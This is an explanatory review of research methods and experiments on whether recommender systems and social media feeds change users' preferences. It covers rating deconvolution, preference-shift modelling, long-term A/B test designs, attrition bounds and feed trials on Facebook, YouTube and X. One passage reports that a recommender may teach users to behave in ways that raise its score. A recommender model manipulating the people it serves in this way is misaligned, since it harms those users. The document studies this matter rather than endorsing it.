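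LaunchCast's listeners had a similar reason to rate strategically, since their ratings influenced their own stations. That could help explain why so many said they often rated songs they hated, though some may just have liked to complain. Random slots don't solve this problem, because Ines doesn't know which slots are random and will be just as careful with them.

Ashton and Franklin list three explanations for why a recommender that keeps learning might predict its users better over time. It may have learned about them, they may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Strategic clicking makes the third explanation harder to recognise, because some of the "teaching" is users working out how the system works.

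### Can we recover people's own ratings from one snapshot?

Some researchers have tried to remove the recommender's influence from the data mathematically. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) use a single table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and no information about when anyone gave a rating. They write the observed table as

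$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}}$$

where $R_{\text{true}}$ contains the ratings that reflect people's own preferences and $R_{\text{recom}}$ is the recommender's contribution. They acknowledge that nobody can separate the two without strong assumptions, and they make five:

1. The recommender works from similarities between items, and adds a rating wherever a user followed its suggestion and agreed with it.
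2. A single probability in each round can stand in for the record of who followed which suggestion, which would be unknowable without interviews.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. Its influence shrinks by a constant factor $\alpha$ with each round of feedback.
5. This influence is weak enough for the sum over all rounds to converge.

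After adjusting for differences between users' averages and between the sizes of items' ratings, these assumptions give

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}}\left(I - \alpha R_{\text{true}}^{T} R_{\text{true}}\right)^{-1}$$

A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into shared patterns of taste, such as a tendency for people who like one horror film to like others. If a pattern's true strength is $\sigma$, its observed strength is

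$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma}{1 - \alpha\sigma^2}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1, a weak pattern of strength 0.2 grows by 4%, to 0.208, while a strong one of 0.8 nearly triples, to 2.22. The method reverses this growth by shrinking the strong patterns most. It then compares the corrected ratings with the observed ones and classifies ratings that depart from a straight-line relationship between the two as affected by the recommender.

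In simulated data with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method identified recommended items well. In real data, it flagged 4–5% of ratings in Jester, a collection of joke ratings with no recommender, compared with 27% in Netflix and 28–38% in three MovieLens datasets. The most controlled comparison comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which two groups of about 7,000 people rated the same 48 songs. The method flagged 15% of ratings in the group that could see how often others had downloaded each song, and 11% in the group that couldn't.

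So the score responds to some kind of feedback, but it also flagged about a tenth of the ratings in a group with neither a recommender nor download counts. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings, which surprised Sinha and colleagues. They suggest that common features of alcoholic drinks, such as the age of a wine, might be responsible. If so, the method can misclassify a real pattern in people's tastes as the effect of a recommender. Netflix scored lower than MovieLens, which Sinha and colleagues take as a sign that Netflix's recommendations matched people's true tastes better, but the datasets also differ in size and in which films they cover.

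The method is even less suited to detecting preference change. The model keeps $R_{\text{true}}$ fixed, so it cannot represent a user who came to love horror films after watching several recommended ones. The method also counts the influence of friends and advertising as part of people's own ratings. It is best understood as a way to find ratings that a recommender appears to have encouraged.

### Can a model predict how preferences would move?

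Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, do allow preferences to change. Their method uses the history of what each user saw and chose, and has four steps:

1. A neural network reads the history so far and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. A choice model, which the researchers assume in advance, converts those preferences into a probability for each item on the screen. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual choices likely.
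3. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the method generates the next screen that this recommender would show, simulates a choice from it and adds both to the history.
4. It repeats this step by step, many times over, and averages the resulting preferences.

The choice model makes an item more likely to attract a click if it suits the user better:

$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ on screen})\; e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

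Here $u$ is the user's preferences, $x \cdot u$ is how well item $x$ matches them, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks better matches. A related version of the method estimates a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

The researchers judge a predicted path against the same two baselines as in their penalty: the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. They treat the shift as suspicious if she likes the items she chose but would have disliked them under both baselines.

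The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation given the exact rules for how the simulated users changed. It also predicted fairly well how preferences would drift under random recommendations, although its training data came from other recommenders.

The predictions were less accurate when the researchers used them to evaluate recommenders. For the system trained only for long-term engagement, the items people chose had a true total value of -1.09 according to the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The learned model estimated 2.05. The sum of this measure, current engagement, and value by initial preferences was 9.7 points lower for this system than for the one with a penalty for shifting preferences. The model estimated a gap of 6.0. It still ranked the two systems correctly, which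 may be enough for choosing between them, but it made the worse system look considerably safer than it was.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe real people's true preferences to check such a model. The researchers therefore used a simulation, in which users followed the same choice model that the method assumes. The results show that the method can recover preferences when people choose in roughly that way, but they give no evidence about whether real people do.

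Predicting real choices accurately would not fully answer that question either. Suppose a viewer picks news over cooking 73% of the time when the screen shows one of each, and a year later picks it 88% of the time. In the formula, $\beta$ times the difference in how well the two items match her preferences has risen from 1 to 2. Her preference for news over cooking may have doubled, or her preferences may be the same and she may choose more consistently, which means a higher $\beta$. If the product doubled for every pair of items, both explanations would predict the same choices on every possible screen, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

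Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices. They did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, because the network's built-in assumptions were good enough to pick out the right preferences. The network still did fairly well when they tested it with an incorrect model of how users choose, and the error tended to make its predictions of choices worse. Checking those predictions is therefore useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that leave them unchanged. Carroll and colleagues add that real people probably change in more complicated ways than the simulated users, for example because their beliefs about the world change.

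### Measuring preferences outside the feed

A more direct approach is to measure what people want when the recommender doesn't choose the options. Surveys are the simplest way to do this, and they can reach people who have left the platform. Ines could say in January and December how much she would like to watch political clips. But surveys have problems with wording and misreporting, and she may not know what she would enjoy. The feed may also have changed what she thinks of as a "political clip", in which case her two answers could be about different things.

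Measuring willingness to pay gives people a reason to think about their answers, because they may have to spend real money. Researchers could ask Ines how much she would pay for a month of political coverage and for a month of cooking videos, then actually sell her one of them at a randomly chosen price. However, the amount she names also depends on her income and on what she could watch for free, and both may change during the year. Measuring willingness to pay outside the app doesn't fully remove the app's influence either, since *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* notes that earlier research found that recommendations affected economic behaviour as well as ratings.

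A common menu avoids the problem of different people seeing different options. Everyone chooses from the same list, with the same descriptions and in a random order, at the start and again at the end. This method comes closest to the strict definition of a preference, because the researchers know which options each person turned down. But any short menu is artificial, and people may choose carefully from it but watch whatever comes next at home. Political clips from January will also be stale by December, and replacing them changes the menu. Asking people how much they expect to enjoy each option would help separate new information from new tastes, but it would bring back some of the problems of surveys.

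Finally, researchers can look at behaviour outside the app, such as the magazines Ines buys or the meetings she attends. If she starts going to political meetings, her interest clearly extends beyond what the app shows her. But other companies' algorithms choose much of what she sees elsewhere online, and her friends may be using the same app. Many preferences also have no obvious outlet outside the app. Someone who has come to love ten-second videos of glassblowing may not act on it anywhere else, so unchanged behaviour elsewhere wouldn't mean that their tastes had stayed the same.

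## Which study designs separate changed users from different users?

Even a perfect questionnaire would only give researchers a score for each person who answered it. If the average score on the video app rose over a year, the cause could be new users, an election or the app itself. Whether researchers can tell these causes apart depends on which groups of people they compare.

The table shows how six designs deal with four problems: turnover, self-selection into content, natural change (how people would have changed over the year anyway) and circular measurement (inferring what people want from their clicks on a feed that the platform chose). A "yes" is correct only if the assumption in the last column holds. An "outside measure" is one that doesn't depend on the feed, such as a survey.

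| Design | Removes turnover? | Removes self-selection? | Removes natural change? | Removes circular measurement? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section (a new sample at each date) | No | No | No | Only with an outside measure | The same kinds of people use the app at each date |
| Fixed panel (the same people at each date) | Yes | No | No | Only with an outside measure | People who drop out changed as much as those who stay |
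| Cohort comparison (older and newer users on one date) | Partly | No | Partly | Only with an outside measure | Cohorts differ only in how long they have used the app |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with an outside measure | The feed doesn't affect who drops out, and participants don't influence each other |
| Trial with a common follow-up period | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As for a randomised trial, and both groups see the same thing during the follow-up |
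| Trial combining choice and assignment | Yes | Yes, and measures it | Yes | Only with an outside measure | As for a randomised trial, and people choose in the trial as they would elsewhere |

A chart of what the average user watches each month is a repeated cross-section, so it can't rule out any of these explanations. A fixed panel follows the same users over time, which removes turnover but not the effect of outside events such as an election.

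A cohort comparison might compare people who joined the app two years ago with people who joined last month. Both groups have just lived through the same election, so its effect on people in general can't explain a difference between them. But people who join early may differ from people who join late. On Reddit, the 2016 cohort was more polarised than earlier ones from the start, so comparing cohorts at the end of that year would have confused the effect of time on the site with differences in who joined. The older cohorts had also lost the members who quit.

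This comparison becomes much more informative if chance decides when each person starts, which is roughly what researchers at Google arranged.

### Giving both groups the same page again

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly gives each user the existing version, A, or the changed version, B. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to measure effects that take longer to appear than most such tests last. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, they studied how the adverts people see on Google's search page affect their readiness to click on adverts later. *User learning* is a change in how the same users respond after repeated exposure. The researchers call it *ads blindness* when people become less inclined to click on adverts and *ads sightedness* when they become more inclined.

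Running an A/B test for longer doesn't isolate user learning. Suppose a page with more adverts lowers the click rate by 2 points in January and 3 points in March. People may have learned to ignore adverts, or the season or another update to the search page may have made the immediate effect larger. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* reports that correcting for such changes with statistical models proved basically impossible. User learning is often much smaller than the immediate effect, so even a slight shift in the immediate effect can hide it.

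An A/B test can be followed by a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version. Any remaining difference between them then comes from what they saw during the test. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups behaved alike to begin with.

From January to March, one group on the video app might get a feed that is 90% news, while another gets 50%. From April, both get 50%. If the first group then clicks on 12% of the news items and the second on 10%, the difference comes from their earlier feeds, or from chance if the groups are small.

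This requires both groups to see the same thing in April, which is harder to arrange with a personalised feed. The groups would have the same software, but it would have recorded more news clicks from the first group and might keep showing them more news. Something similar probably happened in the field experiment where a temporary intervention left users with slightly more celebrity content afterwards. To prevent this, the operator could delete what the recommender learned during the trial, or show both groups the same fixed list of items. Search adverts depend heavily on what someone has just typed, so this was probably less of a problem for Google.

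A post-period can also miss changes that fade quickly. Once both groups see the same page, they start getting used to it, and the difference between them may shrink before anyone measures it well.

### Comparing long exposure with first exposure

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, which may take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second experiment, which gives version B to a new random set of users each day. These users come from a large pool that otherwise gets version A, so nearly all of them have little or no experience of B. Google tells users apart by cookies, small files that a website stores in a person's browser. The researchers call the combination a *cookie-cookie-day* design because one experiment assigns each cookie once and the other reassigns them daily.

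Let $T_s^t$ be the average response on day $t$ among users who first got version B on day $s$. User learning by day $t$ is then

$$T_0^t - T_t^t$$

Both groups see version B on day $t$, but one has had it since the start and the other has just received it. Suppose that on day 60, users with version A click on 10% of adverts, newly exposed users of version B click on 8.8%, and users who have had B for 60 days click on 8%. Version B then has an immediate effect of -1.2 percentage points, and user learning lowers the click rate by a further 0.8 points. If adverts attract fewer clicks in December, the rate falls in both groups using B, so the seasonal effect largely cancels out when they are compared.

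This design is a cohort comparison that randomly assigns people to cohorts. Unlike an ordinary cohort comparison, it doesn't require early and late joiners to be naturally alike.

Hohnhold and colleagues used this design to follow users through ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. People's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, at a similar rate in all ten cases. The curves were roughly exponential, so each day users covered about the same fraction of the remaining distance. Some changes made people more willing to click and others less, depending on the average quality of the adverts. The measure of quality included how relevant an advert was and how good the page it linked to was.

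These findings led Google to roughly halve the number of adverts on its mobile search page over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. A short A/B test could have favoured more adverts, because it would have ended before people learned to ignore them.

This is good evidence that exposure can change how people respond to the same page. The researchers also ran negative controls, which check for effects where there should be none, and tested whether larger changes in exposure had larger effects. They argue that a flaw in the experiment is unlikely to explain why advert quality predicts the results so reliably.

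But ads blindness need not be a change in preference. Someone who has seen many irrelevant adverts may reasonably expect the next one to be irrelevant too, or stop looking at that part of the page out of habit, and still want a cheap flight as much as ever. The design separates induced change from turnover and seasonal effects, but it can't distinguish a change in preference from a change in belief.

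### The same design at LinkedIn

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) applied the design to a social media feed in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. They varied the minimum gap between adverts from 3 to 9 (the usual setting was 6). Each group with a fixed setting had about a million members. Another group of about 50 million mostly had the usual feed, with a 0.42% chance of getting the changed setting instead.

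Showing members adverts more often made them less likely to click on each one over time, and showing adverts less often made them more likely to click. These long-term changes were much smaller than the immediate effects, and most were still developing after three months. The changes were largest among less active members. Daily users settled into new behaviour quickly, perhaps because they saw more adverts in their first few weeks.

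There was a measurable long-term effect on the number of different members who interacted with the feed, but not on the total number of interactions. Yan and colleagues suggest that active members account for most interactions, which hides changes among everyone else. A total can therefore stay flat while some people gradually stop taking part.

LinkedIn could use member accounts instead of cookies, which avoids a serious weakness in many online experiments. Someone who deletes her cookies appears as a new participant and may be randomly assigned to the other group. *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* reports that people with cookies in both the treatment and control groups are more engaged and spend more. Restricting the analysis to cookies present from the start prevents people from moving between groups but limits the study to people who keep their cookies. *Pitfalls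 of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that unstable cookies, survivorship and selection can all produce apparent long-term effects.

### Estimating learning from an ordinary experiment

The Google design needs extra groups of users and changes to the software that runs experiments. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose estimating user learning from an ordinary A/B test at Microsoft, with one treatment group and one control group. If $T^t$ and $C^t$ are their average responses in period $t$, the estimate is

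$$(T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1)$$

This *difference-in-differences* estimate is the treatment group's change since the first period minus the control group's change. If clicks rise by 5 points in the treatment group and 3 in the control group, the estimate of user learning is 2 points.

One of their examples is a test on Microsoft's news homepage, msn.com, which replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it by 27%. The increase looked like a success, but it shrank rapidly from day to day, and the method detected a statistically significant decline in the effect on total clicks. Sadeghi and colleagues think people clicked because they expected to reach Outlook.com, then tried the same button again or the one next to it, until they worked out what had changed. They stopped the test early to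 spare users the annoyance. People presumably wanted the same things from the page throughout.

The simpler method's main advantage is that a company can use it without changing how it runs experiments, but it is also more precise. In the version of the Google design that Sadeghi and colleagues analyse, a new group switches to the treatment in each period, so a 14-day test might divide its users into 14 groups. The simpler method needs only two groups and compares each with its own past. In a simulated 14-day test where the effect faded at a true rate of 0.333, the simpler method gave an average estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered design gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which makes it almost useless for estimating that rate in a test that short.

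The simpler method requires a stronger assumption, that the treatment's immediate effect stays constant. Suppose a feed with more partisan clips raises partisan viewing by 2 points in September and by 5 in November, because the approaching election makes the clips more interesting to everyone. The simpler method would count the extra 3 points as user learning, but the Google design would not, because someone who first got the feed in November would respond as strongly as someone who had had it since September. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that such interactions are rarely large enough to matter much. That may be true of buttons and page layouts, but it is harder to assume for political content in an election year.

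In their other example, some users of a Microsoft application saw a special page about new features when they first opened it after an update, while others saw the regular page with a small notification. Each group had about 300,000 users. The special page reduced views of the regular page by 3.11% in the first week and by 1.23% in the third, when the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers interpret the fading effect as user learning. But the special page appeared only once, so it may just have replaced one view of the regular page, in which case the effect would fade even if nobody learned anything.

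Counting each person's days of exposure instead of calendar days doesn't solve the problem either. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that people with five days of exposure are probably the most engaged users. If a change affects them differently from other users, its effect will appear to grow or shrink with exposure because the sample shifts toward them.

### When people drop out of a trial

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but selection can return through *attrition*, in which people drop out before anyone measures the outcome. If the treatment affects who drops out, the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be similar.

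Suppose a trial on the video app has 1,000 people in each arm, and the treated arm gets a feed with more partisan clips. In both arms, 600 people score 2 for interest in such clips and 400 score 8. The feed doesn't change anybody's score, but it irritates 200 of the low scorers, who quit before the final questionnaire. Nobody in the control arm quits.

| Group | People scoring 2 | People scoring 8 | Average |
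|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm, everyone | 600 | 400 | 4.4 |
| Treated arm, those who stay | 400 | 400 | 5.0 |
| Control arm without its 200 lowest scores | 400 | 400 | 5.0 |
| Control arm without its 200 highest scores | 600 | 200 | 3.5 |

The treated arm's remaining members average 0.6 points more than the control arm. The feed caused this difference by changing who stays, but it looks like a change in what people want. The cookie-cookie-day design has the same weakness, since users who have had version B for 60 days have also had 60 days to quit because of it.

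*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) provides a way to calculate how large this problem could be. Lee studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Lee's method estimates a range for the effect on people whose outcomes would be observed in either arm. For the app, these are the people who would stay whichever feed they got.

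Everyone left in the treated arm belongs to this group. The control arm also contains about 200 people who would have quit if they had been in the treated arm, but nobody can tell which 200 they are. The share of the control arm to remove is

$$p = \frac{\text{share staying in control} - \text{share staying in treatment}}{\text{share staying in control}} = \frac{1 - 0.8}{1} = 0.2$$

The method removes this share of the control arm's scores from the bottom and, in a separate calculation, from the top. If the 200 people had the lowest scores, the remaining control group averages 5.0 and the feed had no effect. If they had the highest, it averages 3.5 and the feed raised interest by 1.5 points. The effect on people who would stay either way therefore lies between 0 and 1.5, a range known as *Lee's bounds*. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions or more information.

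The width of the bounds depends mainly on the difference between the shares of people the two arms lose, rather than on the total lost. In the Job Corps data for week 90, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but Lee's estimated bounds on the wage effect were only 4.2% to 4.3%. At the end of four years, allowing for sampling error, he could rule out effects below -3.7% or above 11.2%. An older method that fills in missing wages with the most extreme plausible values gave bounds of about -75% and 80%.

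The bounds don't cover the people who quit. The 200 irritated users may have changed their minds about partisan clips after leaving, in either direction.

### The assumption behind Lee's bounds

Lee's method requires *monotonicity*, meaning that the treatment affects staying in only one direction. The feed may make some people quit who would otherwise have stayed, or make some stay who would otherwise have quit, but not both. This holds automatically in the example, since nobody quits without the feed. Lee says that in general the data can't prove monotonicity.

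Monotonicity seems doubtful for a partisan feed, which could plausibly drive away people who dislike politics and keep people who love it. Suppose the treated arm again loses 200 low scorers, while the control arm loses 200 high scorers who found its feed dull. Both arms keep 800 people, so the formula removes nobody. The treated arm averages 5.0 and the control arm averages 3.5. Lee's upper and lower bounds therefore both equal 1.5 points, even though the true effect on everyone's interest is still zero.

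Equal dropout rates therefore don't show that a trial is sound. Researchers should also compare what the remaining people in each arm were like at the start. In this example, their original scores would have averaged 5.0 and 3.5, which would reveal the problem. Lee describes this kind of check, which works only if researchers measured something that distinguishes the people who left each arm.

He also discusses a method by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't require monotonicity. It can give useful bounds if the shares of users who stay in the two arms add up to more than 100%. In the example they add up to 160%, and the bounds are 0 to 4 points. This range contains the correct answer but is too wide to be very useful.

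If each person also answered the questionnaire at the start of the trial, researchers could compare how much the stayers in each arm changed. Here they would find no change in either arm. But this comparison can still mislead if people whose interest was already falling are more likely to leave, because the feed would then appear to have kept up the interest of those who stayed.

The best remedy is to find the people who left and ask them the same questions. Lee notes that more intensive data collection can fix non-response. It couldn't help him observe the wages of people without jobs, but people who quit a video app still have preferences. A researcher who collects email addresses at the start can still survey most of each original group, if people answer.

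### Measuring departures along with learning

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) estimates user learning and departures (*churn*) together. Its example is a streaming service that adds an advert between streams. People may click on the adverts at first and then learn to ignore them, while some get annoyed and leave.

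The method produces two results. The long-term effect is the lasting difference in clicks per active user after learning has settled. The change in remaining lifetime value is the difference in total future clicks, counting people who leave as making none. If 1,000 control users and 800 remaining treated users each click once a day, the effect per active user is zero, but the treated group makes 200 fewer clicks a day.

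To estimate learning more precisely, the researchers use every group of users who joined the experiment on a different day. For example, they can measure two days of learning by comparing day-0 entrants with day-2 entrants on day 2, and again by comparing day-1 entrants with day-3 entrants on day 3. In general, each comparison is

$$T_k^{t+k} - T_{t+k}^{t+k}$$

They then average these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations, this produced confidence intervals averaging 0.38 in width, compared with 0.76 for the cookie-cookie-day estimate and 1.08 for difference-in-differences. Estimates of the long-term effect itself improved less, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.15 or 0.16.

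Simionato and colleagues started their simulations with 14 days of click records from 41,768 real users, all of whom had the same version of the service. They added an artificial, fading increase in clicks and removed some of the treated users. In a set of simulations designed to show the conflict between clicks and churn, an ordinary analysis of the first week found a positive effect of 0.32. The long-term effect per active user was only 0.02, and the change in remaining lifetime value was -0.70 because the departures removed more clicks than the early increase added. This last figure is a total over future days, so its size isn't directly comparable with the other two.

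A company looking only at active users would have concluded that the adverts were harmless, which is a good argument for measuring departures. But the researchers built this pattern into the data, so the result is not evidence that adverts on a real service would cause the same pattern. The total also depends on extending fitted curves far beyond the two weeks of records.

The method doesn't solve the selection problem in the trial with 200 irritated users. Simionato and colleagues specify how many treated users leave, but not whether they differ in taste from those who stay. If they differ, the effect per active user combines learning with a change in the mix of users. Counting absent users as zero works for clicks, because they make none, but not for preferences, because Ines is still interested in politics after she deletes the app.

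### Letting some people choose

The average effect in a standard trial may hide a large effect on people who seek out partisan clips, or on people who normally avoid them. Some trials therefore assign content to one part of the sample and let the rest choose their own.

The logic is simplest with two options. Suppose a study randomly assigns people to three groups: one has to watch partisan clips, one has to watch cooking videos, and one can choose. Let $P$, $K$ and $F$ be the groups' average scores for interest in politics afterwards, and let $c$ be the share of the free group who pick partisan clips. Because assignment is random, about the same share of each group would pick partisan clips if they could choose.

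People who prefer cooking watch the same thing in the free group as in the cooking group, so they contribute nothing to the difference between $F$ and $K$. The difference comes entirely from people who prefer partisan clips. The same reasoning works the other way round for $P$ and $F$, which gives

$$\text{effect on people who choose the clips} = \frac{F-K}{c}$$

$$\text{effect on everyone else} = \frac{P-F}{1-c}$$

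If 40% choose partisan clips and the averages are 4.7, 4.0 and 4.4, the clips raise interest by 1 point among people who would choose them and by 0.5 points among those who would not. An ordinary trial would show only the average effect of 0.7 points. This calculation assumes that having a choice doesn't itself affect people's answers. It would be wrong if, say, people resisted clips they had to watch but not the same clips when they chose them.

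With three options, the averages no longer provide enough information. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, address this by asking everyone beforehand what they would choose. Their study had 7,298 American participants and proceeded as follows:

1. Participants said whether they would prefer an article from Fox News (a conservative outlet), MSNBC (a liberal one) or the Food Network.
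2. They answered unrelated questions and did distraction tasks, so that their stated preference would be less likely to influence a later choice.
3. Chance put half of them in a free-choice group and half in a forced-exposure group.
4. The free-choice group picked an article to read, while chance picked one for each person in the other group.
5. Everyone answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

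The two political articles were nearly identical, except that the MSNBC version supported legalising marijuana and the Fox version opposed it. In the free-choice group, people who preferred and read Fox scored 0.16 higher than people who preferred and read MSNBC. An ordinary survey of the two audiences would show this kind of gap but not what caused it.

The forced-exposure group makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap came from reading the article. Among people who preferred Fox, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one raised the score by about 0.035. If they had all read the MSNBC article, the gap between the audiences would have been about 0.125. So on this measure, roughly a fifth of the gap came from the article, and the rest was there already.

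The effect was slightly larger, about 0.04, among people who would rather have read about food. It was smaller and not statistically significant among those who preferred MSNBC. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues say that the effects on people who preferred entertainment reached nearly half the existing differences between partisan audiences. On their main score, however, the effect was only a quarter of the existing difference (0.04 compared with 0.16).

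The other four fifths may include Fox's earlier effects as well as self-selection, since people who chose Fox may have been watching it for years before the experiment. The trial measures only the immediate effect of reading one more article. The questions also mix beliefs with values, since one asks whether marijuana use increases violent crime and another whether it is morally wrong.

These estimates also assume that people's stated preferences match what they would actually choose. The researchers can check this in the free-choice group, where they know both what people said they preferred and what they picked. They use any mismatch to calculate bounds on the effects. The widest bounds allow people whose choice differed from their stated preference to hold any opinion. Narrower bounds limit how far these people can differ from others who stated the same preference, and the researchers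 test how large that difference could become before the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The short list of options also matters. When the researchers tried offering several kinds of entertainment, such a large majority chose it that studying the people who still chose news would have required a much larger and more expensive sample. With only one entertainment option, 41% of the free-choice group picked Fox and 28% picked MSNBC, which is probably far more than would pick them from a real feed.

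In longer trials, people may also refuse the option they are randomly assigned. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) deals with this by comparing people who report the same preferred option. Some of them would take that option whatever their assignment, so they don't contribute to the difference between the assigned groups. The estimate therefore applies only to people who would accept the alternative. It leaves out anyone who would refuse to give up partisan clips for a month, and they may be the people whose preferences the clips have affected most. The calculation works even if people misreport their preferences, but the groups then can't be interpreted as people who share a preference.

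## What have randomised experiments with social media feeds found?

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different social media feeds in several trials. The results are easiest to compare when separated into what people saw, what they did on the platform, and what they said in surveys. Survey answers about politics mix beliefs with preferences.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran a set of trials with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent much less time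 on the platforms. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, reports that neither this change nor a separate reduction in reshared posts altered political attitudes.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become less polarised when they see less from their own political side. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of participants, whether or not the posts were about politics. Of 28,296 eligible participants, 23,377 (82.6%) completed at least one survey after the election. Those who dropped out before then did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

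On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them like-minded. The share of posts from sources with no clear leaning rose more than the share from sources on the other side, which rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

The treated group spent about as much time on Facebook as before. Their total clicks, reactions and likes on posts from the other side rose by 0.11 standard deviations, but their chance of engaging with any one of these posts fell by 0.06 standard deviations. For like-minded posts, total engagement fell but the rate per post rose. An analyst with only the logs could therefore conclude that interest in the other side had grown or shrunk, depending on the measure. Nyhan and colleagues interpret the higher rate for like-minded posts as a sign that people seek out congenial content. The rate might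 also have risen because only the best-matched posts still ranked high enough to appear.

The surveys covered eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation (hostility toward the opposing party), how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the other was 0.056. Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.12 would be about a quarter of a point.

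This null result is precise enough to make it unlikely that cutting like-minded content by a third for up to three months had a sizeable average effect on these attitudes. But if 5% of people had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers looked for larger effects in particular groups, defined for example by ideology or digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

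The trial also tested only reduced exposure to like-minded sources. The researchers chose this for ethical reasons and acknowledge that increasing exposure might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) increased one-sided content on a website they built to resemble YouTube. It showed real YouTube videos about gun control in one study and the minimum wage in two others. Participants watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. This took 23 minutes on average. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, compared with two in the balanced version.

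The three studies recruited 7,851 Americans and analysed 6,044, after excluding repeat participants and people with no engagement. Nearly all the exclusions came from two studies run on Mechanical Turk, which lost about a third of their participants this way. The researchers surveyed people about a week before the session and again straight after it.

If people had picked videos at random, the slanted version would have increased the share from the first video's side by about 12 percentage points. This is less than the difference between 75% and 50% because one click on an opposing video reverses the slant of the next set. The actual increase was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals. In both versions, people with an existing leaning chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random. So both the feed and people's own tastes influenced what they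 watched, and here the feed mattered at least as much as their tastes.

The slant had little effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the studies could reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third study, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and had an effect of 0.05 on moderates who started with a conservative video. For conservatives in the gun study, the 95% interval extended up to 0.04, which is equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

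Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video. With slanted recommendations, those who started with the conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions, but with balanced recommendations there was no discernible difference. Liu and colleagues take the first result as reassurance that their studies could have detected an effect of the algorithm. But the contrast between the two results is itself a hint of such an effect, because only the recommendations differed. The hint is weak, since one result can be significant and the other not just by chance.

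In a fourth study, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage and could not choose what came next. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new, so people can learn from a feed without a detectable change in their policy views.

These studies give good evidence against large, immediate effects on most viewers for these two issues. They can't show what happens after months of viewing. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led these users to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

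### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Sorting posts by political side does not separate polite arguments from insults. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile posts directly, using a browser extension to reorder X users' feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight elements, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post counted as hostile if it contained at least four.

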